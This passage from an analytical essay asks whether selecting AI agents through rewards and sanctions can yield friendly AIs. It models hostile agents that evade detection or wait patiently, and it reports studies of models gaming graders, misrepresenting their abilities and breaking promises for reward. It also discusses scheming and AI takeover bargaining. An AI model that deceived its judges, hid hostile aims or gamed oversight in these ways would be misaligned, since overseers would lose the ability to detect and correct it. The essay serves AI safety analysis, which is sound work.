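| Willis and colleagues | The choice of model and instruction | Simulated users copying successful peers | Yes, when writing strategies | No neutral version, but mutation was unbiased |
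| Huynh and colleagues | The choice of model | A calculation from measured payoffs | Yes | Comparison with random choice of model |

Only the first two experiments let new variants arise from old ones. The others mostly selected among a fixed set of models or instructions. This makes their results easier to interpret, but it leaves out the bias of whatever produces the next generation, which Pilgrim's experiment suggests could be a large influence. If a model writes the prompts for its successors, for example, its habits may change the population as much as the market does.

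None of the studies produced new model weights, though several selected among existing models, which changes how common each set of weights is. The lack of new weights matters because people can see what selection has done when they read a prompt that says "Silence is mandatory", but if the same tendency arose in a model's weights, they would have to discover it from the model's behaviour.

The games were also much simpler than the economy in which real agents would compete. Players usually had two or three moves, they couldn't acquire outside resources, and the researchers knew exactly what each move was worth. An agent could not win by hiding a defection, bribing the judge or copying itself without permission. Cooperation benefited other agents, so even a population that cooperated perfectly could have been as bad for humans as the sellers who kept their price agreement.

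None of these experiments measured motives, since labels such as "Collective" refer to an instruction and the scores measure conduct. Claude's refined aggressive strategies cooperated much of the time, and most of the models in the disaster game gave resources away when it helped nobody. To learn whether selection had made a population friendlier, researchers would have to compare agents before and after selection on tasks that affect people, with no reward for good conduct and no sign of being watched.

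## Selection for appearing friendly

People who reward AIs will seldom know more about motives than those experimenters did. They have to decide whether an agent should get more computing power based on what it does and, sometimes, what it writes about its reasons. The fifth premise of the selection argument is that this evidence is enough for them to tell friendly agents from hostile ones.

The selection term of the Price equation makes the difficulty precise. Let $z$ be 1 for a friendly agent and 0 for a hostile one, and let $v$ be 1 if the judges think it is friendly and 0 if they don't. As in the earlier model with two types of agent, a good verdict adds $r$ successors, a bad one takes away $s$, and hostility itself adds $g$. An agent's fitness is then $1 - s + (r+s)v + g(1-z)$, and its covariance with friendliness is

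$$\mathrm{Cov}(w,z) = (r+s)\,\mathrm{Cov}(v,z) - g\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

The incentives, $r+s$, affect motives only through $\mathrm{Cov}(v,z)$, the covariance between verdicts and motives. If nothing about an agent's motives can be inferred from its conduct, this covariance is zero and larger rewards have no effect on motives. The other term favours hostile agents whenever hostility gives an advantage and both kinds of agent exist.

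Verdicts can become uninformative in two ways. *Evasive* agents act against human interests but are hard to catch. If they pass this trait on, sanctions remove the agents that are easy to catch and leave the evasive ones, so the verdicts get worse over many generations. *Patient* hostile agents do nothing wrong as long as cooperation benefits them. This requires no evolution, because an agent that plans far enough ahead can work out in the first generation that it should behave well. Better detection helps against evasive agents but not against patient ones, which have not yet done anything to detect.

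### Early success with evasive agents

Suppose that half of a population is friendly, 49% is overtly hostile and 1% is evasive. As before, a good verdict adds 0.10 successors, a bad one removes 0.40, and hostility adds 0.10. The judges wrongly accuse 10% of friendly agents. They catch 60% of overtly hostile agents but only 20% of evasive ones. This gives friendly agents a fitness of 1.05, overtly hostile agents 0.90 and evasive agents 1.10.

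| Generation | Friendly | Overtly hostile | Evasive | Agents judged hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 35% |
| 10 | 81% | 17% | 3% | 19% |
| 30 | 92% | 1% | 7% | 11% |
| 60 | 75% | 0% | 25% | 12% |
| 84 | 50% | 0% | 50% | 15% |
| 150 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 20% |

For about the first 25 generations, the policy seems to work very well. Friendly agents increase because they have many overtly hostile agents to replace. Evasive agents increase even faster, but from such a small number that hardly anyone would notice. Once the overtly hostile agents are almost gone, evasive agents can gain share only by replacing friendly ones.

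The friendly share is about 50% in both generation 0 and generation 84, and the incentives are the same. Yet the share rises by 3.7 percentage points in the generation after generation 0 and falls by 1.2 points in the generation after generation 84. In generation 0, judges approve of 90% of friendly agents and 41% of hostile ones. By generation 84, they approve of 80% of hostile agents. The judges evaluate agents the same way throughout, but selection has made their verdicts less informative.

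They would have little reason to worry, because by generation 30 the share of agents they judge hostile has fallen from 35% to 11%, close to the 10% that false alarms alone would produce in a completely friendly population. When half the population is hostile again, the share judged hostile is still only 15%. Someone who relied on this figure might expand the programme or give agents more freedom at about the time friendly agents began to decline.

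If evasive agents began as one in a million, they would become as common as friendly agents after about 280 generations instead of 84. How long that takes depends on how often developers replace their agents. Eighty-four generations would take more than a year and a half if agents were replaced weekly, and 84 years if they were replaced yearly.

Evasive agents don't always win, however. At a detection rate of 20%, their expected rewards and sanctions cancel out, so their fitness is 1 plus whatever they gain from hostility. If that gain is below 0.05, friendly agents do better. People could lower the gain by giving agents fewer opportunities to profit from harm, and concealment might also use up some of an agent's resources. Alternatively, the judges could catch more than 30% of evasive agents, though the next evasive variant may be one that the improved judges miss.

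### Organisms that behaved differently under test

Much simpler programs have evolved to pass a test without having the trait it was supposed to measure. The computer scientist Charles Ofria worked with digital organisms, which are mutating, self-copying programs like those in Tierra. He wanted to study their evolution without letting them get faster at copying themselves. Whenever a mutant appeared, his system measured its copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied itself faster than its parent did.

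*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), a collection of researchers' anecdotes by Joel Lehman and colleagues, describes digital organisms whose copying speeds rose when they should have stayed level. The organisms had evolved to respond to differences between the test environment and the main one, so they did not copy themselves in the test but copied themselves quickly outside it. Ofria tried to remove the difference, but this did not solve the problem. He succeeded by tracking copying speeds in the main environment and eliminating organisms that outpaced their ancestors there.

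These organisms had no motives and no idea that anyone was testing them. Some mutants happened to do less in the test, so they survived it and left descendants. AI agents could go through the same process without intending to deceive anyone. But the organisms reproduced far more often than AI agents do, so we can't use the anecdote to estimate how soon this would happen to AIs. Ofria's solution is encouraging where people can observe the relevant behavior in ordinary use, as they easily can with copying speed, but an agent's willingness to harm people may not show until it has an opportunity.

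Müller and colleagues compare the problem to antibiotic resistance. Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they argue that any attempt to control evolving AI will, "unless 100% efficient", favour whatever can get around it.

The analogy is right about the direction of selection among hostile agents, but it doesn't imply that people should weaken sanctions. In the example, the judges accuse evasive agents twice as often as friendly ones, so larger incentives still help friendly agents. Doubling both the reward and the sanction would give friendly and evasive agents the same fitness, 1.10. A bigger increase would put friendly agents ahead, until hostile variants appeared that the judges accused no more often than friendly ones.

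### Agents that compete for approval

In markets for AI agents, the judge is often a customer the agent could mislead. Pilgrim and colleagues summarise a 2026 experiment in which Ying and colleagues had agents bid for contracts. The agents reflected on their results, rewrote their own instructions, and developed ways to misrepresent what they could do, which won them more contracts.

The agents changed themselves, and no bidders joined or left the population, so the growth of deception belongs in the transmission term of the Price equation. But the experiment also suggests that if clients kept the agents that won and dropped the rest, a bidder that described its abilities accurately would be at a disadvantage, at least until clients checked the finished work.

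El and Zou (2025) fine-tuned the models themselves to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting. According to Pilgrim and colleagues, the agents then showed more harmful behaviour. Nobody had rewarded harm directly, but it seems to have come with the approval, much as short and wrong answers came together in the arithmetic market.

Both results concern the step on which the fifth premise depends, in which someone judges an agent's output and decides how much to reward it. In both, competition for a good verdict made agents behave worse. Neither result shows that an agent was concealing a hostile motive, since an agent can exaggerate simply because exaggeration has worked.

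### When everyone cooperates

Even a judge who never made a mistake about conduct would fail to screen out hostile agents that behave well while they wait. Some people who write about futures with many AIs think that evolution favours agents that want resources and can wait for them, and that other values make fairly little difference to which agents spread. An agent that wants human civilisation to flourish in a thousand years and one that wants to fill the galaxy with paper clips would both begin by earning money, investing it and staying out of trouble. On this view, competition may remove some selfish, short-term desires but will leave preferences about the distant future mostly unchanged.

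This should reassure anyone who fears, like Hendrycks, that competition will destroy good values, but it weakens the selection argument. Suppose 10% of a population of patient agents are friendly and 90% are hostile. They all cooperate, the judges wrongly accuse a tenth of each kind, and no agent gains anything from hostility because none has acted on it yet. Every agent has a fitness of 1.05, so the covariance between friendliness and fitness is zero. Apart from chance, the friendly share will still be 10% after a thousand generations, although people will have benefited greatly from the agents' good conduct during that time.

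Critics answer that even if evolution doesn't oppose any particular value, it is very unlikely to favour the ones people care about. They think anything short of preserving those values almost perfectly would be a catastrophe. They suspect that the agents best at acquiring resources will tend to be destructive, and they point out that agents can spread through violence or imitation as well as through patient saving.

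The reply is that if evolution doesn't favour any particular values, the future depends on what the agents want, which people can influence by building them well. Those who take this view accept that evolution might favour particular values if agents could not delegate reliably to others, or if building agents whose values stayed the same took a great deal of resources.

Both sides have a point, but neither gives much support to the fifth premise. If competition doesn't affect agents' values, the developers who build the first agents determine how many are friendly, and later rewards only keep agents peaceful. If competition does favour destructive agents, rewards have to overcome that as well. Critics also suggest that people could remove bad agents in a world where there are many agents and none quickly gains a decisive advantage, but the bad agents would have to reveal themselves first.

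Some hostile agents will want immediate results, and others will misjudge when they can act safely. Sanctions remove these agents first, so the hostile agents that remain will be more patient on average than the original ones. A long period without incidents is then weaker evidence of friendliness than it appears, because a population of patient hostile agents would also produce one.

### Training can reward the wrong motive

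Training can also produce a model whose motives don't match its conduct, before anyone chooses among finished agents. In *reinforcement learning*, a grader, usually another program, scores a model's attempts at a task, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes patterns of computation inside the model as competing for influence over what the model does. A pattern gains influence if it causes behaviour that scores well.

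Under a simplified version of this process, the essay identifies three kinds of motive that could all earn the highest possible score.

- *Fitness-seekers* want high scores, or influence over what the model does after its release, as an end in itself. A *reward-seeker*, which wants the score, is the standard example.
- *Schemers* want something else in the long term and score well so that they keep their influence until they can get it.
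- *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing users, that happen to add up to a high score.

The motive that developers intended usually isn't among the highest-scoring ones, because graders make mistakes. If a grader accepts some faulty programs, a model that aims only to write correct ones will score lower than a model that aims to write whatever the grader accepts. But training doesn't always produce the highest-scoring motive, because it stops well short of perfection and the model begins with habits learned from human writing, which may include many of the intended ones.

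The follow-up essay *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that motives which produce identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour after release. A model that wants long-term power will complete its training tasks and may later try to disable oversight. A model with a mixture of narrow habits would be much less likely to attempt anything so unfamiliar.

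*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of a model behaving well for a bad reason. While working on a programming task, the model notices that it could cheat, reasons that the grader would probably catch it, and so does the work properly. A grader that sees only the program will reward this model as much as one that never considered cheating.

### Testing for reward-seeking

OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research ran an experiment to try to separate the two. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took two copies of the same model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. One set implied that the grader wanted one thing while another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wanted the opposite. The other set reversed these preferences. If each copy then did what its documents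 implied the grader wanted, the model was sensitive to what it believed the grader wanted.

Højmark and colleagues conveyed the grader's preferences through training documents instead of stating them in the prompt. If the prompt states the preferences, a capable model may recognise the test and respond with whatever it thinks the tester would like, as some models did. Training on documents changes what the model believes without revealing the test.

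The researchers applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, which was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could finish the job only by breaking that promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
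|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In the right-hand column, where both versions believed that the grader valued honesty, the late version kept its promise more often. This is worrying for anyone who wants to select friendly AIs, because a judge known to reward honesty would have preferred the late version, even though its honesty depended far more on what it expected the judge to reward.

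In 14 sets of programming tasks, the late versions also sided with the grader more often than the early ones did, even on trivial matters such as quotation mark style. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that had learned to cheat for reward. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

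The result is limited because the o3 versions had not gone through the safety training that a company would normally add before release, and the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. It also may not hold for every model. In December 2026, vigji tried to replicate the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

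The variety of the training may explain such differences. *Physics of RL* presents a simple mathematical model in which an AI can solve each task either with a task-specific skill or by reasoning about what would be rewarded. Suppose a developer divides a fixed amount of training among a hundred kinds of task. Each specific skill gets about a hundredth of the practice, while reasoning about rewards can be useful in all of them. As long as this reasoning gives some advantage and carries over between tasks, adding more kinds of task makes reward-seeking more likely to dominate.

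Teun van der Weij and colleagues have since developed a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common (*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, Apollo Research, 2026). They tested it in several training set-ups and intend it to give researchers a common way to test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

More varied training is the usual remedy when a model learns the wrong lesson, so it would be a problem if it also favoured reward-seeking. If a model has learned to run to the right because the coin was always on the right, developers can put the coin somewhere else. But a reward-seeker that correctly works out what each grader rewards will score highly in every new situation too, so its scores won't reveal that it has learned the wrong lesson.

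A reward-seeker willing to harm people for a good enough score would count as hostile, but it may be less dangerous than a schemer. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* notes that copies of a reward-seeker generally don't share a goal, since each wants reward for its own current actions, and that modest payments would satisfy many fitness-seekers. Incentives could work quite well on such AIs. But Redwood Research thinks that fitness-seekers far more capable than humans would pose an enormous risk of loss of control.

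### Can developers breed deception out?

Boudry doubts that today's models deceive anyone in the sense that matters to evolution. He thinks they produce deceptive text because they learned from human writing, in which people often lie. If a researcher puts a model into a story about a rogue AI, it continues the story, just as it will declare its love if the story is a romance. For deception to evolve, he argues, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations and pass on their deceptiveness.

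Boudry is right that nobody has shown this happening in a population of AI agents. The o3 results are harder to explain as storytelling, though. If the models had only been acting out what their documents described, there would be no obvious reason for the grader's influence to grow during training while that of other authorities changed much less. The fifth premise is doubtful whether or not the models deceive in Boudry's sense, because a judge who cannot distinguish a friendly agent from one playing a friendly character will reward both.

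Boudry also replies that companies retrain deceptive models and so select against deception, which is a stronger argument. He cites Will Rinehart's argument that competition between companies has improved alignment, since newer models score better on tests of it. OpenAI similarly reports that its models' scores for beneficial traits rose substantially between o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5.5 Thinking in April 2026. When OpenAI added a small amount of training on such traits to a mostly standard mixture, the model's alignment improved even in situations well beyond those in the training data.

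How much testing helps depends on what the developer does with models that fail. Suppose a developer has 100 candidate models, of which 60 are friendly, 30 are hostile and fail the test, and 10 are hostile and pass. Discarding the 30 that fail lowers the hostile share from 40% to 14%. If the developer retrains them instead, and 20 become friendly while 10 only learn to pass, the hostile share is 20%. Both policies help, but every remaining model now passes the test, so only a different kind of test could lower the share further. If a new test caught half of the 10 hostile models left after discarding, and the developer discarded those too, the share would fall to about 8%.

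Højmark and colleagues worry that retraining often teaches a model what is rewarded in particular settings without changing its goals. They cite an earlier study in which training against misconduct carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being evaluated has already affected alignment test results.

Developers can select against some hostile motives by rewarding one thing in training and checking for another before release. *The behavioral selection model* describes an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model that only wants reward accepts, and the developers then know not to release it. But the test favours schemers, models that want influence after their release, because they have a reason to refuse. A schemer that can't reliably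 distinguish a test from a real opportunity may still reveal itself in the test.

Even good tests leave out the most important case, a situation in which an AI could actually succeed in going rogue. Carlsmith (2025) calls such situations "dangerous inputs" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*. Developers can imitate them but can't safely create a real one, so they have to infer how the AI would behave there from how it behaves when they could still stop it.

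### Looking inside the model

Researchers may be able to judge AI agents by more than their behaviour, because they can record everything that happens inside a model while it works. Dog breeders had no such access to a puppy's brain. If researchers could recognise hostile motives in these recordings, hostile agents that behave well while waiting for an opportunity would lose their main protection.

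In one exercise, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, and four other teams who did not know the objective tried to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included examining the model's internal activity and searching its training data. But all four teams knew they were looking for something, and they examined one model rather than comparing thousands of variants.

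No one can yet fully explain how a large model works, and what a model writes about its reasons can't replace such an explanation. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can act on its beliefs about a grader without stating them, and that its written reasoning often doesn't match what it finally does. Some reasoning about graders appears only in a model's internal activity.

Imperfect inspection tools could still change the outcome in the three-type example. If inspection raised the detection rate for evasive agents from 20% to 40% while false alarms stayed at 10%, the fitness of evasive agents would fall from 1.10 to 1.00, and friendly agents would then outgrow them.

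But once people use an inspection tool to decide which agents to copy, its readings become another visible trait. Selection will favour hostile variants that the tool misses, just as it favoured those that the original judges missed. Developers could slow this by keeping some tools out of copying decisions and using them only for occasional checks on the whole population. In generation 30, when the judges' figures look excellent, a tool that detected every evasive agent would find about 15 in a random sample of 200. The developers could then suspend the programme before friendly agents lost their majority.

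## What happens when AIs no longer need human resources

Suspending a programme has an effect only if its managers can withhold what the agents need. The sixth premise of the selection argument is that people will keep that power. They may lose it gradually, as AIs find ways to obtain one resource after another. Human rewards could stop determining which AIs spread long before people stop running the power stations.

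### What an AI would have to obtain

An AI is *self-sufficient* if it can obtain computing power, energy, maintenance and replacement without human consent. Ajeya Cotra of the AI evaluation organisation METR proposed a stricter test in January 2026: the AIs must be able to keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. To keep running, they would have to repair and eventually replace their power plants, buildings and chips. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. After that, they would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres.

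Today's AIs fail this test, but they are much closer to independence for some resources than for others.

| Resource | What AIs can do | What still depends on people |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Sell goods and services, bargain with suppliers | Most customers, and the banks that hold the money |
| Computing power | Run on rented servers or, in experiments, on computers they have broken into | Owners who keep the machines running |
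| Energy | Use whatever supply their servers have | Building, fuelling and repairing power plants |
| Chips | Help engineers with design | Mining, manufacturing and factory know-how |
| Repair | Control robots in a limited range of tasks | Most physical maintenance |
| Legal standing | Act on behalf of an owner | Owning property and signing contracts |

Money is probably the easiest of these resources to get. Cotra gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of something Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't do, but that may be out of date, since the later Claude Opus 5 could form price agreements, break them and bluff its suppliers. Suppose an agent costs $40 a day to run and earns $50. Every four days it saves enough to pay for another copy's first day, and if the copy also finds $50 of work a day, the agents can multiply until they run out of customers. They still need people to buy from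 them and a bank to hold their money.

An AI that steals computing power doesn't need money to buy it. *Import AI 467*, an issue of Jack Clark's newsletter, describes a prototype virus that breaks into computers and runs AI models on their processors to work out how to infect more. Such a virus still depends on the computers' owners to pay for electricity and replace broken parts.

Legal standing is different because people could grant it at any time. Salib and Goldstein favour granting it because it would give AIs something to lose. Hendrycks recommends giving AIs no rights for several decades because rights would limit people's influence over which AIs succeed. Both have a point, since an AI with its own bank account could be fined but could also rent a server without anyone's permission.

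### Robots, repairs and chip factories

Cotra thinks AIs might pass her test within five years and are more likely than not to pass it within ten. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave them less than a 10% chance of passing it within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that they never will.

Six years before the debate, Lee wrote about Starship, a company whose small wheeled robots deliver lunches along pavements. The robots worked well and seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere, perhaps because profits are low and maintaining them takes human labour. A robot that could replace people throughout industry would be much harder to build, because it would need hands that can grip an object without crushing it and would have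 to work for years without constant repairs.

Cotra replies that factories already produce thousands of humanoid robots a year, and that poor control software is probably their main limitation. If so, better AI would make existing robots more useful, and manufacturers could quickly build more. She also mentions that very capable AIs might not need humanoid robots, because they could design tiny machines, perhaps partly biological, that copy themselves.

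They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks it could take decades to restart the world's chip factories if everyone in the industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, because thousands of workers know which settings keep a particular machine from failing. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on this knowledge because it is valuable, and she expects AIs to get better at learning by trial and error.

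Lee's examples are good evidence that physical work is slow to automate when human engineers do the automating. They are weaker evidence about a period in which AIs do most of the engineering. His more durable point is that machines can do 99% of a job and still need a person for the rest. For example, if a mineral comes from only one mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine when the machinery jams.

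Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people currently keep the world's AIs running, and would like researchers to track this number. A much smaller workforce might be enough if an AI could direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces. Lee thinks that arrangement may be possible a decade or more before robots can replace people, though he doubts that a few thousand workers could do everything.

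Human control could therefore end well before AIs pass Cotra's test. An AI that could hire, deceive or coerce enough workers would not need the consent of governments or its developer, even if it could not survive human extinction. Cotra thinks AIs might take over the world and keep control while still relying on humans for important physical tasks.

People's influence over an AI also depends on whether it needs particular people or just somebody. City residents depend on farmers, but no single farmer can make a customer behave better by refusing to sell them food. Similarly, if a thousand companies rent out servers and one will host any agent that pays, the other 999 have little power over hostile agents. People can use AIs' dependence to influence them only if they can refuse together.

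### The dependence share

The earlier model of rewards and sanctions can include this. Let the *dependence share*, $d$, be the degree, from 0 to 1, to which human-controlled rewards and sanctions affect an AI's growth. At 1, they have their full effect, as in the original model. At 0, they have none. Multiplying the reward and sanction terms by $d$ gives

$$w_F = 1 + d\,[(1-q)r - qs]$$

$$w_H = 1 + g + d\,[(1-p)r - ps]$$

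and subtracting the second from the first gives

$$w_F - w_H = d(p-q)(r+s) - g$$

In the first example, where the judges detected 60% of hostile agents, $(p-q)(r+s)$ was 0.25 and hostility added 0.10. Friendly agents then spread only if $0.25d > 0.10$, so the dependence share $d$ must be above 0.4.

Suppose that it starts at 1 and falls by 0.02 each generation, and that half the agents are friendly at the start.

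| Generation | Dependence share | Friendly share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 79% |
| 20 | 0.6 | 89% |
| 30 | 0.4 | 91% |
| 40 | 0.2 | 89% |
| 50 | 0 | 81% |
| 65 | 0 | 50% |
| 80 | 0 | 19% |

Selection turns against friendly agents in generation 30, when human incentives still have 40% of their original effect, because the incentives no longer outweigh the gain from hostility. The change would be easy to miss because the friendly share falls by only two percentage points over the next ten generations, and four-fifths of the agents are still friendly when human influence ends.

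Patient hostile agents make the change more sudden. While such an agent behaves well, it receives the same verdicts as a friendly agent and has the same fitness, $1 + 0.05d$. If it starts acting on its hostility, its fitness becomes $1.10 - 0.20d$. It would therefore do better to switch once $d$ falls below 0.4, the same point at which selection turns against friendly agents. Selection takes many generations to alter the population, but all the waiting hostile agents could switch in the same week. Some may wait longer, because early misconduct could provoke people into restoring control.

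Detection may get worse at the same time. Judges can read an agent's records and inspect its internal activity largely because it runs on servers that they or their partners control. If the agent moves some of its work elsewhere, they see less of it. Suppose the difference between the detection and false-alarm rates shrinks in proportion to $d$, from 0.5 to zero. The condition becomes $0.25d^2 > 0.10$, which raises the threshold for $d$ from 0.40 to about 0.63. However, hostile agents are easier to identify once they stop pretending, though by then people may be able to do less about them.

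Hostile agents can also spread when average dependence on humans is high. If 95% of agents are friendly and completely dependent, while the rest are hostile and have a dependence share of only 0.2, average dependence is 0.96. But the hostile agents have a fitness of 1.06 and the friendly ones 1.05, so the hostile agents spread. Sanctions help select for independence in this example because a hostile agent loses from human verdicts on average, and so leaves more successors if they affect it less. A friendly agent gains from them and does better by remaining dependent. Regulators should therefore pay most attention to the agents that rely on them least.

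### When taking is easier than accepting

Reciprocity favours helping humans only while they have something to offer AIs. Hendrycks compares humans in this position to ravens, which people rarely help because ravens have little to give back.

*Controlling the options AIs can pursue* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes an AI choosing between its best plan for going rogue, which means seeking power in ways people have not authorised, and its best plan for staying within the rules. Rewarding cooperation makes staying within the rules more attractive. But an AI powerful enough to overcome people easily can take the promised reward along with everything else. Carlsmith is therefore most hopeful about rewarding weaker AIs, which can't get what they want by force.

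Between these extremes, the more likely an AI is to succeed at taking over, the more resources people would have to offer it to cooperate. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* considers an AI that values every additional unit of resources equally and has a 50% chance of taking over. People would have to offer it more than half of all resources to keep it from trying. They could offer less to an AI that values each additional unit less than the one before. The next table compares an AI that values every unit equally with one whose satisfaction grows with the square root of its resources, assuming that a failed takeover leaves the AI with nothing.

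| Chance of a successful takeover | Payment needed if every unit matters equally | Payment needed under the square-root rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% |

Humans would also have to give an AI less to keep the peace if fighting would destroy something the AI wants. In an example from Salib and Goldstein, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each side's expected gain from fighting is then 40% of the original resources, which leaves 20% to divide if they keep the peace.

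An AI with modest or short-term aims, such as better working conditions this month, would accept far less than these sums. Carlsmith is more optimistic about rewarding AIs with such aims. But rewards work less well on AIs that want as many resources as possible over the long run, and these AIs worry people most because they have the strongest reasons to seek power.

Forethought points out that large payments cause a further problem, because an AI that has received a great deal may soon be able to seize the rest. In the model, a large reward now would lower the dependence share later. People could limit this by paying with things that run out and that the AI will need again, such as a month's use of a server, rather than with lasting assets such as its own power plant.

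Offers of rewards also have to be believable. Carlsmith notes that developers often give AIs false information in tests, including offers they don't intend to honour, so an AI may reasonably distrust a real one. He suggests keeping some channels of communication free of deception and building a record of kept promises. Developers could also store copies of today's AIs and reward the cooperative ones later, once better tools for inspecting motives exist. But such promises are worth something only if the people who make them, or their successors, still control the resources when the rewards are due.

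An expected loss of control can do damage before it happens. Salib and Goldstein's model of peace through trade depends on trade having no fixed end. If both sides knew that trade would stop benefiting them after the thousandth exchange, each would expect the other to attack then and would want to strike just before. Each would then have reason to strike earlier still, and the same reasoning leads all the way back to the present. Uncertainty about the date makes an early attack less likely, as does the fact that real wars are rarely so decisive.

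### Could people still have something to sell?

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could keep trading with AIs that surpass them at every task. Their argument relies on *comparative advantage*, which means being able to do something while giving up less than others would. For example, a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would need an hour and charge $300. The lawyer is faster, but her half-hour is worth $500, so she hires the accountant.

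An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to be short of time, but it may be short of chips or energy. Suppose an AI has two ways to get a rack of servers repaired. It can control a robot, which takes 0.2 hours of chip time and 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity. Or it can hire a person, who uses no chip time but needs 4 kilowatt-hours' worth of food and heating to do the work.

| What is scarce | Value of a chip-hour | Value of a kilowatt-hour | Using the robot | Keeping the person |
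|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $10 | $0.10 | $2.10 | $0.40 |
| Energy | $0.10 | $5 | $5.02 | $20 |

When chips are scarce, any wage between $0.40 and $2.10 leaves both the AI and the person better off. The AI needs less energy than the person to repair racks, but it can use its chips for something more valuable. When energy is scarce, the AI would pay at most $5.02, which is far too little for the person to live on. Salib and Goldstein accept this and write that an AI in that position would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and let people starve.

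Critics reply that chips won't stay scarce if AIs can make more of them. In the example, trade stops once a chip-hour is worth less than $1.50, because the robot is then cheaper than the person. Human workers can't multiply or become more efficient the way chips and software can. Horses also had a comparative advantage over engines at some tasks, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their feed.

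Salib and Goldstein answer that an AI with unlimited goals would always have another use for a chip. An AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible, for instance, would never have enough computing power. An extra chip would therefore always have some value, but that value might not stay above $1.50. They also suggest that a very powerful AI might end an energy shortage by building fusion reactors. This could help people by making them cheaper to keep and by making chips the scarce resource again.

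Even profitable trade does not make people safe. Comparative advantage shows that trading with people is better than ignoring them, but not that it is better than taking what they have. Suppose one person's repairs save an AI $1,700 a year, while the land and energy supporting that person would be worth $3,000 a year to it. The AI would gain more by taking these, unless resistance made that too difficult. Salib and Goldstein account for the damage of a conflict for this reason, and they may be right that only an extremely powerful AI could ignore it. People could also threaten to destroy their resources before an AI took them, as retreating armies have burned their crops.

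Repair workers who sell their labour to any AI that pays earn a living but do not select for friendly AIs. Trade would instead favour whichever AIs paid the lowest wages. Human labour can support a high dependence share only if enough workers can identify hostile AIs and refuse to work for them, in something like a permanent strike.

### Fertilised fields and oil states

Farmers have unintentionally tested what happens to a partnership when one side gets what it needs elsewhere. Soybeans and other legumes normally rely on bacteria in their roots for nitrogen, but fertiliser supplies it directly.

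Weese and colleagues (2015) collected root bacteria from plots that had received nitrogen fertiliser for 22 years and from unfertilised plots nearby, then grew plants with each kind. The plants with bacteria from fertilised soil produced 17 to 30% less biomass and contained less chlorophyll. The fertiliser had evidently caused less cooperative bacteria to evolve, although nobody had intended this. A likely reason is that plants with plenty of nitrogen invest less in their bacterial partners, so the bacteria gain less from cooperating.

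In the AI case, however, the agents receiving rewards would become less dependent on the people giving them, whereas the plants, which give the rewards, became less dependent on the bacteria. A closer match would be a company with so much cheap AI labour that it stopped checking which agents served its customers well. The bacteria also had no better place to live, and many of them still fixed nitrogen after two decades. The part of the result that applies to AI is that cooperation can decline while the two partners are still living together.

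States funded by oil or minerals are a more direct comparison. A government that depends on taxes needs a productive population, so citizens can bargain with it by withholding work or money. They have less leverage over a government that can pay its soldiers and officials from oil revenue. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could have the same effect everywhere. If machines produced most of the wealth and did most of the work of government, states would need their citizens less and have less reason to look after them.

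Kulveit and colleagues' argument bears on the second premise as well as the sixth. Even if some humans kept full control over AIs, they might be a few officials or owners who no longer needed anyone else's support. They could then select AIs for loyalty to themselves.

The rulers of oil states are human, though, with relatives, reputations and a need for at least some human workers. An independent AI might have none of these ties. Oil states also differ in how their citizens fare. Norway found its oil after becoming a stable democracy, and its citizens have benefited greatly. Income from resources seems to do less harm where people already have institutions that can restrain the government. If the same is true of AIs, the arrangements people make while they still have leverage could matter after they lose it.

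### Friendliness that persists by itself

Friendly AIs might stay friendly after they no longer need human resources, just as feral dogs do not immediately lose their inherited tameness when they leave human homes. But tameness also depends partly on upbringing, and puppies that meet no people in their first few months usually grow up afraid of them. An AI could likewise become less friendly, even if its weights never changed, if its friendliness depended on its prompt, its memories or regular contact with human users.

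AIs have better ways of preserving their values than dogs do. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, points out that they don't have to age or die, can correct errors in stored information, and could return to an earlier version if their goals drifted. People would have to set up these safeguards beforehand and make sure that the preserved version was truly friendly, since the safeguards would work equally well at preserving the wrong values.

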